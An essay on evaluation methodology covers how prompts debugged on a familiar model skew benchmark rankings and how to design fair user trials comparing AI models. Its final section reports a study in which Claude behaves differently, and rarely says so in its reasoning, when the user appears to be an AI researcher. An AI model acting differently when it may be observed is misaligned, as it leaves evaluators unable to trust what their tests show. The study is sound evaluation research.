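A benchmark run has a user even though it has no participants, because somebody has to write the prompt, connect the tools and write the parser, the code that finds the answer in a model's output. Suppose an evaluator has used model A for a year. She runs a draft prompt on A and reads the failures. A puts its final answer in bold, which the parser misses, so she changes the parser. A often fails to follow the last instruction in a list, so she moves the important instruction to the top. After a week of these changes, she runs model B once with the same setup and publishes both scores.

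Her fixes removed errors that had little to do with A's ability. B may make just as many such errors, but nobody has looked for them. In the score equation, a week of debugging has gone into F(A) and none into F(B). The published method will still look fair because both models received identical prompts.

Small technical choices, such as the answer format and the limit on output length, can matter a lot. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, models had to return each move in a fixed format, and the researchers counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong. With the starting prompt, 0.2% of the moves from Gemini 3.5 Flash were illegal or unreadable, compared with 9.0% from Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, although the prompt listed every legal move. Bad formatting may explain part of that gap. The researchers also ran preliminary tests to choose an output limit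 for each model. Muse Spark used over 8,000 tokens per move on average, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used 12. An evaluator who knew only Haiku might have set a limit of 1,000 tokens for every model, which would often have cut Muse Spark off before it answered.

### How far prompts change rankings

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) measured how prompts affect scores on HELM, a widely used framework for running benchmarks. The study tested six models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and medicine, with five kinds of prompt. HELM's usual prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. The alternatives were the same instruction in a different layout, an instruction to reason step by step, and two methods in which software searched for helpful worked examples or instructions.

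Giving each model the prompt that suited it best raised scores by about 6 percentage points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks. One large reversal was on MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculations from patients' notes. OpenAI's o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the usual prompt, but with the best prompts Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced nearly all of the improvement. It raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the more elaborate software reached only 66.3%. Of the six models, only o3 Mini reasons before it answers without being asked. With HELM's usual prompt, o3 Mini therefore reasoned while the others answered more or less at once, so using the same prompt did not put the models under equal conditions. An evaluator who mostly used o3 Mini would have had little reason to notice, because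 adding the instruction barely changed that model's score.

Some of the reversals are weaker than they look. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best prompt by its score on the test questions, so the winning prompts were partly lucky, and the margin of error on one benchmark is roughly 3 points either way. Claude's final lead on MedCalc-Bench is effectively a tie. But the loss of a 13-point lead is much too large to be chance. o3 Mini stayed in first place on average across all seven benchmarks, though its lead fell from 6 points to 3.

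Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, tuned prompts for each model separately. They tested five models from 2024, whose names they withheld, on three public datasets and five from the software company SAP. For each model, a program called TextGrad revised the instructions over the same number of steps. On the public datasets they also tried a method that tunes worked examples along with the instructions. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau:

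tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when the ranking stays the same, 0 when the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 when the order reverses. It averaged 0.23 for tuned instructions and 0.36 for instructions with examples. Five models make ten pairs, so about four pairs switched order in the first test and about three in the second, ignoring ties.

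These averages probably exaggerate the problem. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions that the models already answered well, tuning helped little, but tau was still −0.11. When scores are close together, trivial changes can reorder them. Sadjoli and colleagues also tuned each prompt only once, so we don't know how much the ranking would have changed if they had repeated the process.

Their individual cases are more persuasive. An open model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest whose size they give, rose to first place on school mathematics problems once it had a tuned prompt. In a task extracting data from delivery notes, another model returned empty values for a sample document until a revised prompt fixed the problem. Anyone who used that model daily would probably have noticed this within minutes.

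*No Loss, No Gain* (2025) gives the clearest example of a prompt reversing a ranking. It tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3 and then ran them on other models. On a geometry task, Llama 3.3 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 72.5% to 62.5% with the original prompt, but lost by 75.5% to 97.0% with the prompt tuned on DeepSeek-V3. An evaluator who had debugged the task on DeepSeek-V3 would have reported that model as 21.5 points ahead instead of 10 points behind.

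### Whether prompts transfer between models

Debugging on one model would do no harm if a good prompt worked equally well everywhere. The three transfer studies described earlier seem to disagree about this. Borrowed prompts usually helped in the chess study, slightly lowered average accuracy in *Surrogate Fidelity* and usually still worked in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as success. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* checked whether a shortened prompt still produced the same output as the full one. The chess study and *Surrogate Fidelity* used a harder test, checking whether a tuned prompt beat an ordinary one. Losses were large even on the easier test. With output randomness set to its minimum, 22 of 30 transfers gave a usable answer, and those averaged 78% accuracy. If the eight failures count as zero, the average falls to 57%.

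The chess models also started with only a one-sentence instruction to find the best move, so almost any sound advice about chess could help. The prompt tuned for Jev alone supplied seven of the 31 gains. Excluding that prompt leaves 24 gains, 16 losses and two ties.

A prompt's content also affects how well it transfers to other models. Some of it explains the task, which any model can use, and some corrects the faults of the model it was tuned on. The method that worked best for Jev produced long instructions about chess. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, whose prompt transferred badly, did best with short prompts made up mostly of worked examples. Length also mattered in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*. The two longest of the shortened prompts worked on every other model, and the two shortest transferred worst, presumably because they had lost details that only the other models needed.

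*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) supports this explanation. It examined four improvements on the kinds of example that a model had originally handled worst, where a prompt is most likely to be correcting that model's own faults. None of the four carried over to two comparable models, and on GPT-4o mini all four became losses.

For a fair comparison, however, it isn't enough to know whether model B does better with a borrowed prompt than with an ordinary one. B has to gain as much as A does. Let g(m, p) be the points that model m gains, relative to a neutral prompt, from a prompt tuned on model p. Testing both models with A's prompt then increases A's lead by

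g(A, A) − g(B, A)

This difference is A's home advantage, and it can be large even when every transfer succeeds. If A's prompt adds 6 points to A's score and 2 to B's, a transfer study will count this as a success, but a benchmark using that prompt will overstate A's lead by 4 points.

Several studies show roughly how large this effect is by running one model with its own prompt and with prompts borrowed from other models. In the programming experiment described at the start, a model scored 2.2 points higher with its own prompt than with another model's. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested a small Qwen model on questions about images. The model scored 75.0% with a prompt tuned on it and between 71.5% and 73.1% with prompts tuned on three other models, a difference of 1.9 to 3.5 points. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested prompts meant to make a model's creative writing more varied.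 Borrowed prompts achieved about two thirds of the gain in diversity that the model's own prompt did.

A prompt tuned on a model isn't always the best one for that model. In the chess study, Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, while the best method of tuning on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%. Software tuned the prompts in all of these studies, often over many trials, so a prompt that a person writes in an afternoon may fit one model less closely. Still, if an evaluator debugs a benchmark on the model that then wins by 2 points, the prompt could easily account for the whole lead.

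### What developers say has changed

Companies that make models publish prompting guides that show what an evaluator might overlook. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers 16 Claude models and links to nine more guides, each for one model or a pair. Anthropic tells developers to assume that any technique described for a specific model was measured only on that model, and to test it before using it on another.

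Some changes to models make old prompts stop working, which evaluators will notice. For example, evaluators used to write the first few words of a model's answer themselves so that the rest would follow a format the parser could read. Claude models from version 4.6 on return an error when a request ends this way. Other changes only lower the score, which is easier to miss. Developers used to write instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" because earlier models used their tools too little. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may respond to such wording by using tools too often.

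Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that the model may refuse if a prompt tells it to write out its internal reasoning as part of the answer, and that a system with automatic fallback will then send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A careless evaluator could record some of Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. Asking for visible reasoning helped more than any other change in the HELM experiment, so an evaluator who learned to do this with older models could run into the problem. An ordinary request to show the steps of a calculation may be harmless, but the evaluator would need to check for refusals and fallbacks to be sure.

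Anthropic also says that instructions written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.5, as discussed earlier. Neither company gives figures for how much old prompts reduce performance, and both benefit if customers blame their own prompts for a disappointing upgrade. The guides are therefore good evidence of what to check, but weaker evidence of how much each item matters.

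### Choosing a rule

Evaluators have four main ways to choose prompts: use the same prompt for every model, average results over many prompts, tune each model's prompt with equal effort, or use each developer's recommended set-up. An invented example shows how much this choice can affect the results.

| Prompt | Score with A | Score with B |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on A | 82 | 76 |
| Tuned on B | 79 | 83 |
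| Neutral | 78 | 77 |

Each model has a home advantage of 5 points. A leads by 1 with the neutral prompt and by 6 with its own, and it trails by 4 with B's. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common prompt, neutral | 78 | 77 | A by 1 |
| One common prompt, debugged on A | 82 | 76 | A by 6 |
| Average over the three prompts | 79.7 | 78.7 | A by 1 |
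| Equal tuning for each model | 82 | 83 | B by 1 |
| Developers' set-ups, where only A's developer has published one | 82 | 77 | A by 5 |

Using the same prompt for every model takes the least work and is the easiest method for others to check. It estimates how well the models do with that exact wording, which is what a company needs to know if it wants to replace the model in an existing product without rewriting anything. It is less reliable as a general measure of the models, because nobody can tell whether a prompt is neutral by reading it. HELM's plain instruction looked neutral but favoured o3 Mini. Debugging the prompt on a third model removes the direct advantage to A or B, but may still help whichever of them is more like the third model.

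Averaging over many prompts suits a product for the public, because nobody can predict how users will phrase their requests. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tried this with six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. They ran about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. The official prompt often gave an unrepresentative score, sometimes near the bottom of a model's range and sometimes near the top. Choosing the best prompt for one model while leaving the other models on their defaults moved that model from fifth place to third.

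Forty prompts require forty times as many runs as one prompt, which is practical for small embedding models but not for an agent that works for hours on every task. The average also depends on who writes the prompts. Forty paraphrases of a prompt debugged on A would keep the examples and answer format chosen for A, and so most of A's advantage. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen reduced this risk by having three different language models write the prompts from a description of the task. The evaluator should publish the spread along with the average, because the average can hide differences that matter to a buyer. In the invented example, B ranges from 76 to 83 and A only from 78 to 82, so B is riskier for a user who is careless with prompts but better for one who is careful.

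Equal tuning comes closest to measuring how well each model performs with its best prompts, within a fixed budget. It suits a company that plans to work on its prompts, but someone has to decide what "equal" means. In the chess study, a thousand calls to GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1.92 and a thousand to Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite cost $0.17, so equal spending would buy about eleven times as many trials with Flash Lite. Equal hours of human work are no better, because an evaluator who knows one model well will find its problems faster.

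Automatic tuning avoids that last difficulty, but many of the programs need a model to suggest revisions, and that model might write better prompts for models in its own family. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash made the suggestions, and Flash Lite, from the same family, gained the most, rising by 7.6 points and overtaking both Luna and Muse Spark. But a method that only selected worked examples, without Gemini's suggestions, also raised Flash Lite by 6.9 points, so the family connection can't explain much of the gain.

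Tuning a prompt sometimes makes a model perform worse. One method of adding worked examples cut Luna's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.2%. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) found that prompts tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo improved GPT-4o by 1.3% to 3.3%, and that further tuning on GPT-4o often eroded the gain. An evaluator should therefore set aside some practice questions that are not in the test, and go back to a model's original prompt if the tuned one does no better on them. Otherwise the rule may penalise a model because the tuning software doesn't suit it.

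An evaluator can use the set-up that each developer recommends, since developers know their own models best. This takes the evaluator little work and estimates the performance a customer would get by following the developer's instructions. However, nobody can see whether the developers put equal work into their set-ups, and a small laboratory may publish no guide at all, as in the last row of the table. Developers also have a reason to choose prompts that raise their models' scores. The benchmark that Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied lets developers supply their own prompts, and most models' official scores were above the median of the scores from the 40 prompts. They point out that this need not be deliberate, since a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development. If the recommended set-ups include different tools, the results compare products instead of models.

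With only two or three models, an evaluator can avoid choosing between these rules by running every tuned prompt on every model, much like a replay test without participants. Two models need four runs, but ten need a hundred. If the same model wins with every prompt, the choice of rule hardly matters. It does matter in the invented example, so the evaluator can't simply say that A is better than B. She can say that A is slightly better without tuning and B is slightly better with it, which is more useful to a buyer.

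Whatever the rule, readers need to know which prompt produced each score. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, who test models for the software company EPAM, store the exact prompt with each result and refuse to compare scores from different contexts (*Beyond Leaderboards*, 2026). They had seen the same configuration change raise accuracy at recognising users' intentions by 4.6 points in one deployment, lower it by 3.4 points in another and have no effect in a third.

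### Whether differences between models outweigh prompts

Setting prompts fairly might be unnecessary if the choice of model affects scores much more than the prompt does. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) made an early case for this view in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini difficult science questions, 100 times for each wording. Changing "please" to "I order you" moved accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but these changes balanced out over the whole set. They concluded that the model's characteristics matter more than the prompting strategy.

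Both of those models are old and come from the same family. The experiment also mostly varied tone, which an experienced user would hardly bother to adjust. Scores did fall when Meincke and colleagues removed the instructions on how to format the answer.

Newer work partly supports them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded benchmark questions for 34 models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did worse and one did better, but their ranking stayed largely the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 prompts about what to deal with first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain, and found no reliable change in four models' choices. Grynets and colleagues found that switching models changed the average number of actions an office agent completed per run from 0.5 to 1.8, while switching the software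 framework around the model changed it from 0.4 to 0.7.

Other results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered prompts in several ways, including paraphrases and added padding, and found the leading commercial models "similarly susceptible" to such changes. The best evidence that sensitivity is falling comes from Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in its coding agent, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This shows that the models no longer needed most of those instructions, but they might still perform worse with instructions written for a rival model.

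In the chess study, none of the six tuning methods improved Luna's average score, but one lowered it by 8.5 points. An evaluator who looked only for improvements might wrongly conclude that prompts don't matter for Luna. A model that gains little from a better prompt can still do much worse with an unsuitable one.

The two sides also partly measure different things. Tests with paraphrases change only the wording of a prompt, while an evaluator who knows A well also supplies the worked examples, the answer format, the tools and the limit on output length. The 34 models also differ greatly in ability, so it isn't surprising that they keep roughly the same order. Buyers usually choose between two or three models near the top, where the gaps are smaller.

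The objection therefore holds only when the models' scores are far apart. Where studies have compared a model's own prompt with borrowed ones, the difference has typically been 2 to 3.5 points, so a model with a 10-point lead will usually stay ahead if the prompt changes. MedCalc-Bench and the geometry task are exceptions. In both, the model that looked weaker had been missing something specific that a better prompt supplied. An evaluator can look for such cases by reading a sample of each model's failures before trusting the scores, spending as long on the unfamiliar model's as on the familiar one's.

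## Designing a trial in which people use the models

Unlike in a benchmark, where the evaluator chooses the prompts, participants in a trial write their own, using whatever they have learned about their usual model. Researchers normally make groups comparable by assigning people at random. This balances ability, but if most participants already use the same model, the group assigned to it will still be more familiar with its model than the other groups are with theirs.

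Suppose a company recruits 100 employees, of whom 80 normally use model A and 20 use model B, and randomly assigns half of them to each model. Each group gets about 40 users of A and 10 users of B, so the groups should be equally able. But about 40 people in A's group already know their assigned model, compared with about 10 in B's group. With the invented scores from the first section, A's group would average 73.0 and B's group 72.2, even though people who know neither model score 3 points higher with B.

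Surgical trials have the same problem, because surgeons tend to specialise in one procedure and an ordinary trial requires them to perform both of the procedures it compares. *Need for expertise based randomised controlled trials* (Devereaux, Bhandari and colleagues, 2005) calls this differential expertise bias. If specialists in one procedure perform 70% of the operations in both groups, the results favour that procedure.

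Devereaux and colleagues surveyed surgeons in a trial of two ways to fix a broken shinbone with a metal nail, with or without first widening the canal inside the bone. Only 74 of 139 surgeons replied. In the year before they joined the trial, those who replied had performed a median of 12 operations with widening and 2 without, and 87% believed before the trial that widening gave better results. Of the 498 patients assigned to the less familiar procedure, 40 received the familiar one instead, while only 5 of 510 patients switched the other way. The survey didn't measure how much these differences affected the trial's result.

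Each of these problems could arise with AI models. An employee assigned to B may expect it to be worse and try less hard, or may secretly open A in another window. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 recommendations for trials that randomly give people access to AI. It advises researchers to log what participants actually use and to define compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. The main analysis should still count everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. Excluding people who didn't comply would remove those who gave up on B, who are probably the ones B served worst.

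### Recording past use and choosing participants

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners about uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes what people can do. The practitioners considered AI literacy, or proficiency in using AI, an important influence on results. One, who works at an AI company, expected a complete novice to gain little from AI but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. The practitioners suggested that researchers could screen for proficiency when recruiting, balance the groups by past experience, give everyone introductory training, or adjust for skill in the analysis.

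All four are sensible for a trial that compares AI with no AI. For a comparison between two models, AI literacy is too broad a measure because it doesn't separate general AI skill from familiarity with a particular model. Someone who had spent 500 hours with A and someone who had spent 500 hours with B would both do well on a test of AI literacy. Two groups could also have the same average score even if nearly everyone in both had learned their skills on A.

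Researchers therefore need a separate record for each model, including earlier versions of it.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Hours of use, from account logs where participants agree | People misremember how much they have used a tool |
| Date of last use, and which version | Habits may be rusty, or may fit an older version |
| Kinds of task | A year of planning holidays teaches little about a model's faults in programming |
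| Saved memory, instructions, prompt files and tools | These may help with only one model |
| Score on a short task without AI | This helps to separate domain skill from skill with a model |

The guidelines recommend collecting such information before assignment, because someone who has just struggled with B might remember using it less than they did. Logs are worth collecting, since correcting one programmer's reported hours in METR's first trial removed the apparent benefit of long practice.

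Whom to recruit depends on what the trial is meant to measure. A trial of performance on first use needs people who are new to both models. Such people may be hard to find and unlike most users, but people who normally use a third model are often a reasonable substitute. Neither A nor B then has a direct advantage, although habits from the third model may suit one of them better. A company that wants to know how well its own staff would currently perform with each model should recruit users of A and B in the same proportions as among its staff.

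The next step is to stratify, which means sorting participants by usual model and then randomising within each category. The guidelines recommend stratifying by AI literacy and domain expertise, and the same method works for familiarity. It gives both groups the same mix of users and lets researchers report the result separately for each kind of user, though it doesn't remove the gap between the models. In the example, they would find that A leads by 2 points among its own users and B leads by 4 among its users, which is more informative than A's overall lead of 0.8.

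These separate results need many more participants. If V is the variance of the estimated lead in the whole trial and a share p of participants normally use A, then

variance of the difference between the two kinds of user = V/p + V/(1 − p) = V / [p(1 − p)]

With equal numbers of each kind, this is 4V, so detecting a difference between the two groups takes four times as many people as detecting an overall lead of the same size. With 80 users of A and 20 of B, it takes 6.25 times as many. It is therefore better to recruit equal numbers, even when B's users are rare, and weight the results afterwards to match the real population.

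Even then, few trials are large enough to detect a small effect of familiarity. The guidelines suggest a strict threshold of p < 0.005 and planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better estimate. A trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect. It would need about 3,300 per group to detect an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the gain from adapting prompts in the image-copying experiment. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants in total. Finding no significant difference between kinds of user therefore doesn't show that familiarity made no difference, and researchers should limit its effect through the design.

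### How long a new model takes to overtake a familiar one

People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. The power law of practice describes this pattern:

T = aN^(−b)

T is the time the Nth task takes, a is the time the first task takes, and b determines how fast people improve. Each doubling of practice multiplies the time by 2^(−b). If b is 0.2, the 2nd task takes 13% less time than the 1st, and the 100th takes 13% less time than the 50th.

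Suppose that people who know A well take 10 minutes per task with it and have stopped improving. When they switch to B, their Nth task takes 16N^(−0.2) minutes.

| Task | Minutes with A | Minutes with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 11 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.3 |

The curves cross where 16N^(−0.2) = 10, so N = 1.6^5, or about 10.5. B is faster from the 11th task onwards. In a trial with five tasks, B would take 13.3 minutes on average, a third longer than A, so the result would favour the wrong model for anyone who plans to use a model for long.

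Researchers who run a longer trial may still pick A if they average over every task, because the slow early tasks raise B's average. That average doesn't fall below 10 minutes until the 28th task. Comparing only the later tasks would show B's advantage sooner. But the average matters to some buyers, since somebody with only 20 such tasks would lose time overall by switching.

The crossing point also depends heavily on the rate of learning. If b is 0.3 instead of 0.2, B is faster from the 5th task, and if b is 0.1, B is not faster until the 110th. Researchers who have no estimate of b can't know in advance how long their trial should be.

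The clearest measurements of such a crossing come from keyboards. *The Design and Evaluation of a High-Performance Soft Keyboard* (MacKenzie and Zhang, 1999) introduced an on-screen layout called OPTI and compared it with the familiar QWERTY. Five students typed with a stylus in twenty sessions of about 45 minutes, each split equally between the two layouts. In the first session they typed 28 words a minute with QWERTY and 17 with OPTI. OPTI overtook QWERTY at the tenth session, after just under four hours of practice with it, and by the last session it led by nearly 45 words a minute to about 40.

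A power law with b at about 0.32 fitted OPTI's results almost perfectly. When MacKenzie and Zhang extended the curve to a fiftieth session, it gave 60.7 words a minute. But they had already calculated from the distances between keys that even an expert could reach only 58.2. The power law has no upper limit on speed, so it is risky to use it far beyond the data. Speed is also limited when people work with AI models, because they can't finish a task before the model has answered.

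A new method also doesn't always overtake the familiar one. MacKenzie and Zhang describe an earlier study in which a new way to enter numbers overtook the standard keypad at the seventh session, and another in which a new text-entry method had not caught up after ten half-hour sessions. More practice might have changed the second result, or the new method might have been worse.

A familiar design can take a lot of practice too. In *An Empirical Study of Typing Rates on mini-QWERTY Keyboards* (Clarkson, Clawson and colleagues, 2005), people new to miniature QWERTY keyboards went from 31 to 60 words a minute over twenty 20-minute sessions. Someone who moves to a new version of their usual model may also have much to learn.

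These numbers can't be assumed to apply to AI models. A keyboard's layout stays the same and typing mistakes show up at once, whereas a model can answer the same prompt differently each time and its errors may be hard to notice, so learning could be slower with a model. It could also be faster, since much of what people know about one chatbot carries over to another. The studies described earlier give no value of b for language models, so a trial needs to measure learning while it runs.

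### Separate groups or both models in turn

In the simplest design, each participant uses one model, chosen at random, so experience with one model during the trial cannot affect work with another. Participants' past experience with the model they usually use can still affect their work, and differences in ability between participants add noise.

In a crossover trial, each participant uses both models in a random order. Comparing each person's results on the two models removes much of the noise. If participants' scores on the two models have a correlation of ρ, a trial with separate groups needs 2/(1 − ρ) times as many participants for the same precision. With ρ at 0.6, it needs five times as many, so a crossover is very attractive when participants are expensive professionals.

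The drawback of a crossover trial is carry-over. In a trial of drugs, researchers can wait until the first drug has left the body. But people won't forget what they learned about a model during a two-week break, and they will probably spend the break using their usual model. *The Problem of Carryover Effects (1 of 2)*, from an online statistics textbook, describes an extreme case, an experiment that ends with a surprise memory test. People who have taken the test once will expect it the second time, so each person can serve in only one condition.

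Randomising the order solves part of the problem. Let D be A's lead among people who are new to both models, and let g be the general improvement between the first and second half of the trial, as participants get used to the tasks. Let c(A→B) be the effect of having used A on a later score with B, and c(B→A) the reverse. Then the average lead of A is

D − g − c(A→B) for people who start with A

D + g + c(B→A) for people who start with B

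D + [c(B→A) − c(A→B)] / 2 over both orders

The general improvement cancels out, and so does carry-over if it is the same in both directions, a condition that *The Problem of Carryover Effects (2 of 2)* also gives. Unequal carry-over, which psychologists call asymmetrical transfer, can reverse the result of an experiment.

The prompting habits described earlier could have this effect. Suppose people who use B first learn to write long prompts, which raises their later scores with A by 6 points, while people who use A first learn to write short prompts, which lowers their later scores with B by 2 points.

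| Order | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 69 with A | 70 with B |
| B, then A | 72 with B | 75 with A |

In the first half, before any carry-over within the trial, B was better by 3 points. Overall, A averages 72 and B averages 71, so A seems better by 1 point.

Researchers should therefore always report the first half separately. They can also test for unequal carry-over by comparing the total scores of the two orders, which here are 139 and 147. But that test compares different people, so it is as noisy as a trial with separate groups, and a crossover small enough to save money usually has too few participants to rule out unequal carry-over.

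Randomizing the order also can't remove the effect of experience from before the trial. Somebody who has used A for a year has in effect used A first, whichever order the researchers assign. A crossover is most defensible when participants know both models well, or neither, and when prompting skill has little effect on how well they do the tasks.

### Practice to a set standard

Another approach is to let everyone practise with their assigned model until they reach a required level, and then test them. Surgical trials often do something similar by requiring surgeons to have performed each procedure a minimum number of times.

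Devereaux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because surgeons go on improving for years. In a study of 15,427 bowel operations, patients of surgeons with at least five years' experience after training had a lower death rate than patients of surgeons in their first four years. Equal practice also doesn't produce equal skill if one procedure is harder to learn. Likewise, ten hours may be enough to master an easy AI model, while people using a harder one are still improving.

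*Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* (Conroy, Blazeby and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that shows what careful training can achieve. In the trial, 26 surgeons operated on 521 infants to find out whether it is better to repair a cleft palate at 6 or at 12 months of age. The surgeons all used the same technique, and its inventor taught them in the operating theatre and certified each as competent before the trial.

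Two surgeons had repaired more cleft palates than anyone else in the trial but had never used the technique before. Even after training, they became about an hour faster during the trial and levelled off only after about 30 operations, while the other surgeons' times stayed stable. So general experience did not replace practice with the technique, and surgeons certified in it could still be learning. The rate of a common complication, a hole in the repaired palate, showed no clear trend with practice. Speed and quality can follow different learning curves, so there is good reason to measure both.

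This learning did little harm to the trial because each surgeon operated on infants of both ages, so it affected the two groups about equally. Learning could affect the two sides unequally when an old technique is compared with a new one, or a familiar model with an unfamiliar one.

Deciding when participants have practised enough is also difficult. *Learning curves in orthopedic and trauma surgery* (2026) found that researchers analysed learning curves in seven different ways and sometimes drew the line between early and later operations arbitrarily. Improvement that follows a power law never quite stops, so researchers have to end training while people are still improving. If they stopped once five more tasks cut the time per task by less than 5%, people in the example above would finish training after 25 tasks with B, when a task takes 8.4 minutes. By the 50th task, they would need 13%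 less time than that.

A better rule is to fix the amount of practice in advance, keep recording scores during the test, and check whether users' scores are still rising faster with B than with A. If they are, the measured gap is a lower limit on B's eventual advantage, or an upper limit on A's if A is ahead. The guidelines also recommend checking for learning and task-order effects.

### Testing people with the model they already know

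Devereaux and colleagues propose a more radical solution, the expertise-based trial. Researchers randomly assign each patient to a specialist in one of the two procedures, and surgeons perform only the procedure they specialise in. This avoids the imbalance in experience. Surgeons are also less tempted to switch procedures, and those on both sides probably favour the operation they are performing.

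In an AI trial, tasks take the place of patients. Researchers recruit experienced users of A and of B and randomly divide a set of tasks between the two groups, with everyone using their usual model. Because participants have already had practice, the trial can compare the models as experienced users find them, without weeks of training first. The design also suits tests of best elicitation, which need people who know how to get the most out of each model.

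The weakness of letting participants choose their model is that the models then have different users. If programmers tend to choose A and marketing staff tend to choose B, A will probably do better on programming tasks whichever model is better. Randomly assigning tasks doesn't help, because it balances the difficulty of the work but not the ability of the people.

Researchers can easily overlook differences between practitioners. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 medical trials of this kind, of which only 12 reported how they had chosen the practitioners on both sides. The typical trial had five or six practitioners per side, so one unusually good surgeon or therapist could have affected the result. Patients of the same practitioner also tend to have similar outcomes, but only two trials allowed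 for this.

In AI trials, a large number of tasks can't make up for a small number of users. If each user does m tasks and the correlation between scores from the same user is r, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be with independent tasks. Twenty users who do 20 tasks each produce 400 scores. If r is 0.1, these provide about as much information as 138 independent scores.

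Researchers can check whether the two groups differ in ability by giving both some tasks without AI, or with a third model that is new to everyone. Tasks with a third model also measure general skill at using AI, provided that habits learned on A and B suit that model equally well.

Cook and colleagues also found that eight of the 43 trials avoided this difficulty by randomly assigning the practitioners themselves to one treatment or the other. An AI trial could do the same by randomly assigning new employees to A or B, letting them work with that model for two or three months, and then testing them. They become experienced users, but because their model was assigned at random, the groups are balanced in ability as well. A company might do this cheaply while it introduces AI tools. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed considered staggered introductions an underused opportunity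 for research.

| Design | Main advantage | Main remaining bias | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | No carry-over between the models during the trial | Past experience with a usual model | First use, or users as they now are |
| Crossover | Needs far fewer participants | Unequal carry-over, and past experience | Short tasks, with people who know both models or neither |
| Practice to a set standard | Narrows the gap in practice | Learning that continues during the test | Performance after practice |
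| Users of each model | Experienced users without training | Differences in ability between the two sets of users | Best elicitation, or a quick test of performance after practice |

For a long-term purchase, random assignment followed by months of ordinary work is the best of these options, if the buyer can wait. For a quick decision, separate groups stratified by the model people usually use are safer than a crossover, though they need more people.

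The surgeons in an expertise-based trial have already mastered the procedure they perform, so a surgeon who switches to the winning procedure can't expect the same results straight away, as Devereaux and colleagues point out. Likewise, a company that moves from B to A will have to give its staff the practice that the trial's users of A already had.

### Accounts, memory and versions

If participants use A with their own stored set-ups but B without any, the trial compares a customised product with a new one. Trials usually control for this by giving everyone fresh accounts with memory switched off, no custom instructions, an empty working folder and the same tools. The guidelines add that the interfaces should be equivalent, since otherwise people may do better with one model because its buttons are easier to find. A shared interface can also hide the models' names, which reduces the effect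 of expectations, although experienced users may recognise a model by its style.

The name on the account may matter too. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues reported that models change their behaviour according to who the user appears to be. They gave Claude 280 user identities and tasks that had nothing to do with identity. They ran the tasks in Claude's coding agent, Claude Code, which shows the model the user's e-mail address. They also put the user's name and occupation in a memory file and the first name in the path of the working folder.

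When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also reasoned before answering more often, by 4 percentage points on one task and 10 on another. The effects were much larger for a few individuals. When the user appeared to be one particular Anthropic researcher, Claude reasoned more often when asked to predict its own behaviour, by 25 percentage points. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 were also less confident with that researcher. Claude mentioned the user in its reasoning in fewer than 1% of the trials that Zhong and colleagues checked, so researchers are unlikely to notice the effect by reading transcripts.

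Most participants in a trial are not famous, and Zhong and colleagues measured tendencies such as confidence and suspicion rather than success on real work. Their results don't show that an ordinary person's account would change a score. But invented people with an e-mail address at an AI organisation produced smaller shifts in the same direction. Staff at a safety institute who test models from their work accounts might therefore see slightly different behaviour from the public. Neutral names and addresses take almost no effort, so researchers may as well use them.

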